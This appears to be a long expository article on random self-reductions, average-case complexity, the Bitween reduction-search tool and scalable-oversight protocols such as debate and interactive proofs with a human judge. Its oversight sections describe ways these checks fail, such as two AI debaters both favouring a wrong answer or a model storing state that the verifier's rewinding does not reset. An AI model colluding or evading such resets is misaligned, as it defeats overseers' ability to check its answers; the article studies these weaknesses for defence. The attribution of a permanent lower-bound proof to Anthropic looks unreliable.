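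If half the queries in each position are satisfiable on average, the verifier expects about 121 or 122 yes answers among the 243 queries in each position. It rejects if any position has fewer than 68. An honest prover is almost certain to pass. A dishonest prover who wants to pass off a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable has to lie at least once in each of the 243 runs. With three positions, at least 81 of these lies must be in the same one. To show 68 yes answers there after hiding 81, the prover needs at least 149 satisfiable queries in that position, about 27 more than expected. The chance of this is less than 0.25% for each position, so the verifier is fooled less than 1% of the time.

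If satisfiability had a non-adaptive reduction, then unsatisfiable formulas would have short interactive proofs, given a little extra information for each formula length. Known results convert these proofs into ordinary certificates, and the collapse follows.

The same argument does not rule out a random self-reduction for graph isomorphism. Such a reduction would only yield an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, which the renumbering test already provides. Graph isomorphism is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, so neither theorem applies.

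Bogdanov and Trevisan can't rely on knowing the share of yes answers, because their queries may depend on the given formula. Their verifier hides each query among many uniformly random ones, for which the share is known. The prover can tell only a few lies without being caught and doesn't know which query is the hidden one, so it is unlikely to lie about that query.

This works if the density ratio is small, meaning that no query is much more likely under the reduction than under the uniform distribution. If the reduction makes some queries far too often, the verifier treats the answers to them as "no". This is allowed because these queries make up only a small share of all questions. A solver that answered "no" to all of them and was right on the rest would still have a low average-case error, so the reduction has to work with it. The verifier must still recognize these queries, and the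 proof uses further interactive protocols for this.

### Adaptive reductions and reductions that use the solver's code

If a reduction is adaptive, one lie can change the later queries. A false "no" in the first round may lead to new satisfiable queries in the second, and the prover can use the extra yes answers to offset more lies. In Feigenbaum and Fortnow's calculation, the number of runs that the prover can newly spoil doubles with each round. Their proof therefore works when the number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length, even with many queries in each round, but it fails beyond that. They listed reductions with more rounds as an open problem.

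The barrier still seems to be known only for non-adaptive reductions that treat the solver as a black box, and *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes it only for these. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that their theorem does not rule out reductions that are adaptive or that use the solver's code.

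There has been more progress on the second. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara found a non-black-box reduction for a problem about the shortest program that outputs a given string within a time limit. Hirahara later proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, all of them have worst-case algorithms that run in time 2^O(n/log n), slightly faster than exponential. Goldberg and colleagues show that improving this to polynomial time is equivalent to efficiently turning a solver for one version of a program-length problem into a solver for a harder version. They also prove that this can't be done with standard techniques, meaning those that still work when every program has access to the same oracle.

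These results would not help to correct an AI model that is good only at satisfiability, because they assume good average-case algorithms for the whole hierarchy. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved a negative result about single solvers in 2007. If NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case, every fast algorithm for satisfiability often fails on some samplable distribution, which can be different for each algorithm.

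### What follows for questions in English

English can express satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. For example, one can ask whether 40 guests can sit at five tables so that none of 60 quarrelling pairs shares a table. The theorems that rule out random self-reductions for NP-complete problems, unless the hierarchy collapses, require the solver's questions to belong to a problem in NP. English can also express harder questions, some of which have random self-reductions, so the theorems do not rule out a random self-reduction for English as a whole.

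For example, one can ask how many choices of values make a formula true. For the formula at the start of this section there are two. Counting these choices is #P-complete, like computing the permanent, and Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that every #P-complete function has a random self-reduction. For counting, it works like this:

1. Translate the formula into matrices whose permanents give the count. Enlarge them, without changing the permanents, to a size that depends only on the length of the formula.
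2. Apply the random self-reduction for permanents modulo several primes.
3. Translate the resulting random matrices back into counting questions about formulas, and put these to the solver.
4. Use the answers to find each original permanent modulo each prime, and combine the remainders. If a number below 77 leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and 5 modulo 11, for instance, it can only be 38.

The count also answers the satisfiability question, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the number of satisfying assignments is greater than zero. The procedure is non-adaptive, and all its queries can be in English. It doesn't contradict the theorems because nobody knows of short certificates for exact counts. A prover could overstate or understate the count, so the verifier's method of limiting lies would fail.

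Satisfiability's difficulty does not rule out a random self-reduction, because much harder problems have them. These include complete problems for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Deciding which player can force a win in certain games is a PSPACE-complete problem. According to Computational Complexity, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to the permanent.

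Going through the permanent requires the solver to have low error on the random counting questions, and a model that is excellent at satisfiability may be useless at these. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that no polynomial-size circuit that uses only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent. The proof does not rule out other methods. When a matrix is small enough for its permanent to be computed directly, the reduction is unnecessary.

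Supervisors might prefer to ask a model only questions where a yes comes with evidence they can check quickly. If those questions form an NP problem that includes satisfiability, the theorems apply, and a non-adaptive reduction that stays within this set would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Also allowing counting questions avoids this obstacle, but supervisors then need a much stronger solver and can no longer check its answers in the same way.

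Most questions people ask in English are of neither kind. For example, there is no agreed formal definition of a fair contract, so we cannot say whether deciding if a contract is fair is in NP. The theorems do not rule out a random self-reduction for such questions, but the route through the permanent does not provide one. That route starts from a formula or program that determines the right answer, and nobody has written such a formula or program for fairness.

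## Bitween: a program that searches for self-reductions

Experts found most of the known random self-reductions by hand, so a problem may have no known self-reduction only because nobody has searched thoroughly. To test how much of the search a computer can do, Erata and colleagues wrote Bitween, a program that looks for self-reductions of mathematical functions. They ran it on a benchmark of 80 functions, ranging from squares and logarithms to components of neural networks.

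### How the search works

One of the 80 functions is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. Bitween starts with a program that computes the function and proceeds in five steps:

1. It draws random pairs of numbers x and r, 30 of them in the main tests, and runs the program at related points such as x, r, x + r and x − r.
2. It multiplies the resulting values together in every combination of up to two or three factors. Such a product, for example σ(x)σ(r), is a monomial. Four values give 35 monomials of up to three factors, counting the constant 1.
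3. It uses linear regression to look for a weighted sum of monomials that equals one of the values for every pair. It drops the monomials whose weights are close to zero and fits the rest again, until only a few remain.
4. It rounds the weights to simple fractions, so that 0.4998 becomes 1/2.
5. It passes the equation to SymPy, a computer algebra program, which puts in the formula for the function and tries to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero.

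The sigmoid satisfies an equation of this kind, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −2:

σ(x + r) = σ(x)σ(x + r) + σ(r)σ(x + r) + σ(x)σ(r) − 2σ(x)σ(r)σ(x + r).

Solving it for σ(x) gives the recovery rule that Bitween found:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

To check the formula, let x be ln 2 and r be ln 3, so that x + r is ln 6. The sigmoid of ln k is k/(k + 1), so σ(r) is 3/4 and σ(x + r) is 6/7. The numerator is 6/7 × (−1/4) = −6/28. The denominator is 36/28 − 24/28 − 21/28 = −9/28. Dividing gives 2/3, which is σ(ln 2).

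Erata and colleagues know of no earlier published self-reduction for the sigmoid. Theirs works because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, and adding r to x multiplies eˣ by eʳ. The reduction for discrete logarithms also relies on the fact that adding exponents multiplies powers.

### What it found

With a fixed set of query functions (x + r, x − r, x · r, x and r), Bitween found reductions for 43 of the 80 functions, taking about five seconds per function. The other methods tested for fitting the equations all did worse.

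In a second version, a language model proposes new query functions and uses Bitween's regression and SymPy check as tools. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, this version covered 64 functions, including 23 that the fixed query functions had missed, but it missed two that they had covered. The baseline was the same model doing the task without the two tools.

| Search method | Share of the 80 functions covered | Reductions found | Equations SymPy could not confirm |
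|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 32% | 48 | 54 |
| Evolutionary symbolic regression | 38% | 61 | 60 |
| Integer programming | 51% | 74 | 29 |
| Linear regression | 54% | 87 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 64% | 250 | 172 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Bitween's tools | 80% | 793 | 26 |

The share of functions covered is more informative than the number of reductions, because many of the 793 follow from one another. For f(x) = x, the best run produced 28 reductions, most of them variations on f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r).

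The tools mainly reduced false positives. The share of Opus 4.1's proposed equations that SymPy could not confirm fell from 24% without the tools to under 2% with them. When a check fails, the tool returns the leftover expression, which the model can often use to correct the equation. The weaker model GPT-OSS-120B made less use of the tools, and its coverage was slightly lower with them (59%) than without (62%).

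Erata and colleagues also tried 17 functions of matrices, quaternions (four-part numbers that can describe rotations) and similar objects. Opus 4.1 with the tools found reductions for all 17, but it also did so without them. Linear regression with the fixed query functions managed 11. One of the 17 functions is the squared length of a quaternion q, which satisfies

|q + r|² + |q − r|² = 2|q|² + 2|r|².

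The paper says that failing to find a reduction does not show that none exists, and its results support this. The best run covered 64 functions and missed 16, but other runs covered eight of those 16. One was the base-2 logarithm, which obeys the schoolbook rule log₂(xr) = log₂ x + log₂ r.

No run is credited with a reduction for the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, but there is an identity for it too. For x and r between −1 and 1,

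artanh x = artanh((x + r)/(1 + xr)) − artanh r.

For example, if x is 1/2 and r is 1/3, the new query is 5/7. The rule then gives ½ ln 6 − ½ ln 2 = ½ ln 3, which is artanh(1/2). The query function combines x and r in an unusual way, and someone has to think of it before regression can find the rest.

### Which identities are random self-reductions

The definition requires every query to be uniform, but SymPy checks only that an equation is true. The researchers then sorted the confirmed equations by hand, and they say they may have missed some that are not self-reductions. Several of the equations they list do not meet the definition.

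Softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores, it is f(x, y) = eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), and the identity found with the fixed query functions is

f(x + r, y + r) = f(x, y).

The identity is true, but adding r to both scores doesn't change the difference x − y, which alone determines the answer. If x is 3 and y is 1, every query has a difference of 2, so a solver that is wrong whenever the difference is 2 gets every query wrong. Relabelling a logical formula has the same weakness, since those queries also stay in the orbit of the original question.

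Softmax has a better identity than the one the language model found. With two scores, softmax equals σ(x − y), so one can add different random numbers r and s to x and y, then recover f(x, y) by applying the sigmoid rule to f(x + r, y + s) and f(r, s). The language model's identity introduces a random third score z and relates f(x, y) to values such as f(x, z) and f(z, y), but each of those queries still contains x or y unchanged.

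Other identities fail for different reasons:

- For e raised to the power x², the model found f(x)f(r) = f(√(x² + r²)). The query √(x² + r²) is never smaller than x, so its distribution depends on x.
- For the error function, which appears in statistics, the best run's only identities state that f(−x) = −f(x). The query is always −x, with nothing random about it.
- For the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, they restate the recurrence f(x + 1) = x f(x).
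- For 1/(1 + tan x), the only identity gives the value of the function at x + r in terms of sines and cosines. It restates the definition and doesn't involve f(x) at all.

The 64 includes the error function, the gamma function and 1/(1 + tan x), so a strict count for that run would be lower.

### The interval from −10 to 10

Even for the sigmoid identity, the distribution of the query x + r depends on x. Bitween draws x and r uniformly between −10 and 10, so x + r can fall outside this interval. It is uniform between 0 and 20 when x is 10, and between −20 and 0 when x is −10, so a single query is enough to tell these two cases apart. As with permanents over the real numbers, no choice of interval completely removes this dependence.

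The paper's example program computes the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), using the first 30 terms of a series to approximate e⁻ˣ. The result is accurate to within about 0.3% for x between −10 and 10, but at x = 20 the program returns a tiny negative number when the correct value is almost exactly 1.

Suppose we try to correct that answer with the sigmoid identity, drawing r from −10 to 10. The query 20 + r lies between 10 and 30, where the program is mostly wrong. For r between −5 and about 9, roughly seven draws in ten, the recovery rule returns a negative number. For larger r it returns almost exactly 0. Voting over many draws doesn't help, because most of them give wrong answers.

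Values of r close to −10 would work, because both queries would fall where the program is accurate. But we would be choosing the queries to suit x, and would need to know in advance where the program's errors are. Drawing r from a much wider interval would make the query distributions for different values of x nearly the same, but the program would have to be accurate over most of that interval, and this one is not.

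Some of the identities meet the definition if we change the set of inputs. For example, the cosine satisfies 2 cos(x) cos(r) = cos(x + r) + cos(x − r). If we draw r uniformly from the full circle, x + r and x − r are each uniform too, because angles wrap around. We can then recover cos(x) by dividing the sum by 2 cos(r), which fails only when cos(r) is zero.

For f(x) = x², Bitween's identity f(x + r) + f(x − r) = 2f(x) + 2f(r) also holds modulo 101. If x is 20 and r is 90, the queries are 9, 31 and 90, and their squares are 81, 52 and 20. Half of 81 + 52 is 16 modulo 101, and subtracting 20 gives 97, which is 20² modulo 101. Each query is uniformly distributed when r is chosen uniformly at random. Bitween can find the algebraic rule from samples of real numbers, but someone still has to choose a set of inputs on which the queries have the right distribution.

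### What Bitween would need for questions in English

Every function in the two benchmarks takes a number or a list of numbers as input, so addition and multiplication are available before the search begins. Three of the five fixed query functions use them directly. The 17 extra functions also take numbers. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix enters Bitween as four real numbers, and matrices can be added entry by entry.

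The language model has more freedom, but its instructions suggest starting from x + r, x − r and x · r, and it builds new query functions mainly from arithmetic and standard functions such as square roots and logarithms. Bitween mostly automates the search for a recovery rule, and it does not create an operation on a set of questions that lacks one.

Suppose the question x is whether a certain contract is fair. Before Bitween could take its first sample, someone would have to supply:

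- a way to draw a random question r;
- an operation that combines x and r into a new question, as addition does for numbers;
- a source of mostly correct answers to all of these questions, in a form that regression can use, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Even then, we could not carry out the last step, confirming the proposed rule symbolically. SymPy can confirm the sigmoid identity because the sigmoid has a formula. Fairness has no formula, so we could only test the rule on more samples. A rule that was wrong for one question in ten would still pass a test of 30 independent samples about 4% of the time, and a search that tried many rules would probably find some that passed by luck.

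The language models in these experiments date from 2025, and current ones would probably cover more of the 80 functions. They might also propose ways of combining English questions. But on functions with known formulas, a quarter of Opus 4.1's unaided proposals failed the check, and English questions have no comparable check.

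## Human judgement as an oracle: why it cannot be evaluated over a finite field

A person can read a contract and say whether it is fair without using a formula. Researchers who design ways to supervise AI usually treat that person as an oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, models human judgement as a function that takes a question, written as an n-bit string, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

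Complexity theorists can check long computations with the help of an untrusted prover by turning yes/no functions into polynomials over a finite field. This method relies on the same algebra as the random self-reduction for permanents, and it needs values of the polynomials that a human judge cannot give.

### Turning logic into polynomials

The best-known result of the method is the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved by extending work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of problems for which a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the right answer by responding to random challenges. Shamir showed that these are exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable when only memory is limited.

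The proof begins with arithmetization, which replaces each logical operation with arithmetic that gives the same result on zeros and ones:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x;
- "x and y" becomes xy;
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.

The formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), which served as an example for satisfiability, becomes

P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz).

P is 1 when the values make the formula true and 0 when they make it false. Adding up P over all eight combinations of zeros and ones therefore counts the satisfying choices, of which there are two. But P also has values at other points, such as (3, 5, 2), and the verifier uses these to check the count without going through all the combinations. Modulo 11, it works like this:

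1. The prover claims that the count is 2 and sends the sum over y and z with x left open, which is 1 + x − x². The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 2.
2. The verifier draws a random x, say 3, where the polynomial is −5, or 6 modulo 11. The prover sends the sum over z with x = 3 and y left open, which is 2y² − y − 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are −3 and −2, which add up to −5 as they should.
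3. The verifier draws y = 5, where this polynomial is 42, or 9. The prover sends P(3, 5, z), which is 6z² + 8z + 3 modulo 11. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 6, which add up to 9.
4. The verifier draws z = 2, where the last polynomial is 43, or 10. The verifier then computes P(3, 5, 2) directly from the formula. The three factors are 4, 4 and 2, and their product is 32, which is also 10.

A prover who claimed a count of 3 would have to send a wrong polynomial in step 1, because the right one gives 2. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false claim goes undetected in each random draw with probability at most 2/11. Over three draws, the chance of missing it could be as high as 6/11, so real protocols use a much larger prime. With a prime near a million, this limit falls to about 6 in a million.

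Problems in PSPACE also contain the phrase "for every", which the proof turns into a product of the values at 0 and 1. Each product doubles the degree, so Shamir's protocol has extra steps to reduce it. The last step stays the same, and Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* (2008) that it is the only step in which the verifier uses the formula.

### A judge at the point (2, 5)

Now suppose that part of the formula is a question to a human judge, J(a, b), where a and b are the bits of the question. There are four possible questions, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the judge says yes to all of them except 00. In the last step, the verifier might need J(2, 5). Nobody can ask the judge that question. In a realistic case, the bits encode English text, and no text has a 2 or a 5 among its bits.

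This judge happens to follow the rule for "or", so we can use the polynomial a + b − ab. At (2, 5) it gives 2 + 5 − 10 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, but this 8 is not a judgement about anything. The polynomial is a low-degree extension of the judge's answers, meaning it agrees with them on zeros and ones and also has values everywhere else. The University of Washington's *IP, PH, and PSPACE* describes extending a function in this way, and checking it at random points, as a key idea of interactive proofs.

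We could calculate it only because we knew the rule. Without one, we have to start from the judge's answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the general formula, which multiplies each answer by a weight that depends on the point and adds up the results. For (2, 5) modulo 11, the weights are:

| Question | Weight | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
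| 00 | (1 − 2)(1 − 5) = 4 | 0 |
| 01 | (1 − 2) × 5 = 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 × (1 − 5) = 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 |

The total is 6 + 3 + 10 = 19, which is again 8 modulo 11. If the judge had also said yes to 00, the total would have been 23, which is 1. A weight is zero only when one of the coordinates is 0 or 1, so every answer here affects the total, and the value remains unknown until the judge has given all of them.

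For an arbitrary judge and n-bit questions, we may therefore need all 2ⁿ answers. Forty bits encode only five characters of text, but there are about 1.1 × 10¹² forty-bit questions. A judge who answered one per second would need about 35,000 years to answer them all.

The judge's four answers together determine the value at (2, 5) only if we also limit the polynomial's degree. The polynomial a(a − 1) is zero whenever a is 0 or 1, so adding it to a + b − ab gives a polynomial that still matches all four answers, but its value at (2, 5) is 10 instead of 8. The formula with the weights gives the only extension in which no variable has a power above one.

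The prover could calculate the extension's value at the random point and send it, but the verifier could not check it against the judge. Running the same protocol on the weighted sum doesn't help, because its last step requires the extension's value at another random point.

A judge could not learn to answer such questions by intuition either. Aaronson and Wigderson describe an observation by Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka that the extension's value at the point where every coordinate is ½, multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of questions with the answer yes. Modulo 11, ½ is 6, because 2 × 6 is 1. The extension of "or" at (6, 6) is 12 − 36 = −24, which is 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 36, which is 3, the number of questions to which the judge says yes. With 40-bit questions and a large enough prime, a person who could answer at this one point would be telling us how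 many of about a trillion questions they would answer yes.

This also prevents a random self-reduction for the judge. If the judge could answer at every point of the field, we could draw a random line through any 40-bit question, as in the reduction for permanents, and correct a wrong answer using 41 others. But modulo 101, the chance that a random point consists only of zeros and ones is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, so the other points on the line would almost never be questions.

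### If someone supplied the extension

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In 1994 Richard Chang, Benny Chor and colleagues proved that it fails for almost every random oracle. A random oracle's answers follow no rule, so the verifier cannot compute the extension in the last step.

Aaronson and Wigderson proved that the theorem still holds relative to an oracle if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of that oracle. For every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã of A, a verifier with access to Ã can check any problem that a PSPACE computation with access to A can solve. The proof barely changes, because the verifier queries Ã for the missing values in the last step. Aaronson and Wigderson call such results algebrizing. They could not prove the stronger version in which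 the computation being checked may also query Ã.

In *Affine Relativization*, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) criticize the definition of algebrizing because it has no meaning for most types of statements and because two algebrizing results might combine into one that doesn't algebrize. These are problems for using the notion to classify proofs, but they do not affect the theorem about IP = PSPACE.

So the obstacle is that we lack access to the extension, and better access to the judge would remove that obstacle. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, point out that human judgement is a computation. If we had a circuit for it, we could arithmetize that circuit gate by gate, like any formula. We have a circuit for an AI model trained to imitate a judge, but checking it would only confirm what the model answers.

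Because nobody has a circuit that computes human judgement, UK AISI's alignment team proposed a rule of thumb in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The rule, which Chen and colleagues quote, is for cases where a human or something similar does the checking, and it doesn't apply to models that prove their answers to a formal checker. Not every result that relativizes is useful, because treating human judgement as an oracle doesn't account for the limits of what the AI systems can work out.

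### Two debaters

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems in 2018. With ideal debaters, debate can also decide every problem in PSPACE, and this result relativizes. A typical PSPACE question asks whether there is a value of x such that for every value of y, and so on, some condition holds. One debater picks the values after "there is" and the other picks those after "for every". At the end every variable is 0 or 1, so any question the judge receives is an actual question.

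The honest debater in this scheme may have to carry out exponentially many steps. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that requirement for computations that are not too long. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes down a plan for reviewing all the published studies. One step of the plan excludes any study with clear methodological flaws, which takes human judgement for every study. The debate then goes as follows:

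1. One debater writes out the whole review, including a prediction of what the judge would say about each study.
2. The other debater points to one step that is allegedly wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, with at most one question to the judge. If the step is right, the first debater wins. Otherwise the second one does.

The number of questions to the judge does not grow with the number of studies. Another version covers judges whose answers vary. In it, the first debater predicts probabilities, and the verifier tests a disputed probability by asking the judge repeatedly.

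Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. If both debaters prefer the same wrong answer, nobody points to the faulty step. Unlike a random self-reduction, a debate also can't correct its oracle, the human judge. The judge's answers count as the truth, so if the judge is wrong about the disputed study, the debate is decided wrongly.

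### One prover and a structured oracle

The protocols of Chen and colleagues use a single untrusted AI system. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation and every oracle. For example, suppose a judge answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the task is to find out whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a verifier has to check every answer to guarantee that the result is correct.

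Their protocol for low-degree oracles avoids this because the verifier makes only one query to the oracle, however many answers the computation needs. Suppose it needs the "or" judge's answers to questions 00 and 11. The prover draws the curve (z − 1, z − 1), which passes through 00 at z = 1 and 11 at z = 2. The judge's extension along this curve is 2(z − 1) − (z − 1)². The prover commits to both polynomials, and the verifier tests them at a random z, say 5. At z = 5 the curve is at (4, 4), where the extension is 8 − 16 = −8, or 3 modulo 11. A prover who lied about the answer to 00 would have committed to a different polynomial, which could agree with the right one at no more than two of the 11 values of z.

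The verifier's only query is therefore J(4, 4), which, like J(2, 5), is not a question. The paper states that everyone may query the oracle at any point of the field. It suggests a database such as the web as a possible application, since one can turn any database into a low-degree oracle. Someone with a complete copy of the database can calculate the extension from its entries, but nobody has a complete table of a person's answers.

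### One prover and a robust computation

The other assumption Chen and colleagues consider is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same whenever no more than a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The oracle can then be anything, including a person. In their simplest protocol for this case, the prover lists every question the computation asks the judge, with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list that makes it impractical to alter later. The prover then shows that the computation gives the claimed output if the listed answers are right. This part doesn't involve the judge, so standard proof techniques work. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε random entries from the list and puts those questions to the judge.

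If ε is 5%, the judge answers 40 questions. A prover who falsifies more than 5% of the answers has at most a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of escaping detection, and repeating the check lowers it further. A prover who falsifies fewer gains nothing, because the output is still correct.

Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a handful of their answers means little. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works best when people make different mistakes. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, warns that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, over time and between judges. It also says that most real computations probably have at least one point where an error ruins the result,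 such as the initial interpretation of the task. One problem on the list is whether there is a general way to make unstable natural-language arguments stable.

Some of the most important safety questions are barely robust. Suppose exactly one of a million planned actions is dangerous, and the task is to find out whether any are. Changing the judge's answer about that action changes the output from yes to no. The computation is robust only for ε below one in a million, so the verifier would have to check nearly every action.

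### Encoding the record instead of the judge

Guan and colleagues also assume robustness, but their protocol needs less work from the verifier and no cryptography. It uses finite fields but never evaluates the judge at a field point. The prover writes a complete record of the computation, including all the judge's answers and every intermediate result, and encodes it with an error-correcting code over a finite field so that the verifier can check it by reading a small part. The verifier also picks some of the judge's answers at random, recovers the corresponding questions, and puts them to the judge as ordinary bits.

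This is feasible because the record is much smaller than the judge's full table of answers. If a computation sends the judge a million 400-character questions, its record contains a million answers plus the intermediate steps. A table of answers to all possible questions of that length would have about 10⁹⁶³ entries.

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptographic fingerprint with rewinding. The verifier saves the AI model's state once the record is fixed, and restores that state before each request for a piece of the record. The model has no memory of the other requests, so it can't adapt its answers to them. Rewinding could also replace the separate copies of a model that a random self-reduction would need. It fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

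The protocol was tested on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from the same image, checked each time whether it detected a certain digit, and took the majority answer. With between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ selections (256 to about 67 million), the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 queries to the oracle. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below 1 in 10¹².

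The number of queries stayed almost constant because the robustness did. In the median case, about 31% of the answers could change without affecting the result. But Guan and colleagues had chosen the images for their robustness, using the first 50 for which the computation with 256 selections accepted the right digit and could tolerate changes to at least an eighth of the answers. With a robustness of 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries.

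They also point out that this experiment did not need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many answers directly. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, which this experiment did not do. For the largest computations, the verifier took about an eighth of the time of a direct calculation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. These figures exclude saving and restoring the model's state.

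### Challenging a debater with related questions

All these protocols require someone to write out the computation in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the case where an AI system can reach an answer in a few steps of its own, but the version for humans would be too long to write down. A debater could then break the problem into smaller problems, and the opponent could pick one to break down further, until the judge can decide. This method runs into a problem that researchers call obfuscated arguments.

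In one example, a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and states, for each interval, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these statements is false. But neither can find the factors, so the opponent does not know which statement to challenge.

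Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting the opponent pose a related problem. The opponent picks two new primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors of the product. If the copy fails, the debate can continue with the new number, whose factors the opponent knows. If it succeeds, the opponent has to find a mistake in the original argument. This works only if the opponent can create problems with a known solution and the first debater cannot tell them from the problems that really come up in the debate.

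This is weaker than a random self-reduction because it has no recovery rule. Knowing the factors of the new number does not help find those of the old one, so the challenge only tests whether the debater can solve problems of this kind.

The method can work for factoring, provided that the opponent draws the primes from the right distribution. It fails for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, where nobody can work backwards from the output to the input. Suppose the problem is to find an addition to a given text that makes the hash function return a prescribed output. Creating a problem with a known solution is then as hard as solving one. If any output is allowed, the opponent can easily create such a problem by picking the text and the addition first, then calculating the output and presenting it as the target. The opponent can create satisfiable formulas similarly, by choosing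 the solution first and then deciding which variables to negate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also tried to ensure that suitable problems exist by having the opponent pick a possible solution at random and, if it turned out to be wrong, pose the opposite problem instead. But opposite problems can be much harder. For example, it is easy to find out whether a network has a route between two points that is no longer than a given length, but NP-hard to find out whether it has a longer one that visits no point twice, so one can't expect the debaters to solve the opposite problem.

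A reader objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against the debater only if the two problems were known to be similarly difficult, and that they did not know how to define such similarity usefully. They had not been able to make the protocol work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) takes a different approach to obfuscated arguments. According to UK AISI, the prover's claims in this protocol are mostly correct when both players have settled on their best strategies. But the result again requires stable arguments, and the proof that a suitable opponent exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

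An opponent could also plant a known answer in an English question, for example by adding an unfair clause to a contract and remembering where it is. But the altered contract would have to look like the contracts that come up in the debate, which requires a way to sample contracts from the right distribution.

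## Yes/no questions in English: combining them and drawing them at random

One can turn any finite set of English questions into a group by numbering them. For example:

- 0: Is Lima in Peru?
- 1: Is 7 an even number?
- 2: Did it rain in Rome yesterday?
- 3: Is this contract fair?

We can add two questions by adding their numbers modulo 4. The sum of questions 2 and 3 is question 1, because 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Adding a random question to the one about the contract gives each of the four questions with equal probability. So English questions can have a group structure, but this one is useless for a random self-reduction, because the answers to the questions about 7 and the weather in Rome don't help us decide whether the contract is fair.

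Some numberings do work. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes, and we give those the odd numbers and the others the even numbers. Then x + r is odd exactly when only one of x and r is odd, so the answers to x + r and r determine the answer to x. But we can only number the questions this way if we already know all the answers. A useful reduction needs an operation that we can carry out without knowing the answers, and the answers to two questions must determine the answer to their combination.

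### Exactly one of two statements

In English, we can combine the questions of whether A is true and whether B is true by asking whether exactly one of the two statements is true. Logicians call this the exclusive or of A and B. Suppose A is "this contract is fair" and B is "Lima is the capital of Peru", which is true. If the answer to the combined question is no, A must also be true. In general, A is true if the combined question and the question about B have different answers.

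If we join A and B with "and", we can't always recover A from B and the combined answer, because when B is false, "A and B" is false whatever A is. Of the 16 ways to assign a yes or no to the four combinations of truth values, only exclusive or and its negation depend on B and always let us recover A.

Both statements must be definitely true or false. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), the answer to a question is "true" if a set of premises implies the statement, "false" if they imply its negation, and "unknown" otherwise. If the premises don't mention the weather, "it rained" and "it did not rain" are both unknown. Exactly one of them is true, so the answer to their combination is yes. Combining "it rained" with itself gives the answer no. Both parts are unknown in each case, so the answers to the parts don't determine the answer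 to the whole.

Asking whether the premises imply that it rained avoids this problem, because that question has a definite answer. It is harder to replace "Is this contract fair?" with such a question without changing what we are asking.

The larger problem is that the combined question contains A word for word. If a solver is wrong about one statement in a million and combines statements perfectly, it is wrong on about 2 in a million random pairs. But if A is one of the statements it is wrong about, it gets the combined question wrong for every B it is right about, and the recovery rule always returns the wrong answer.

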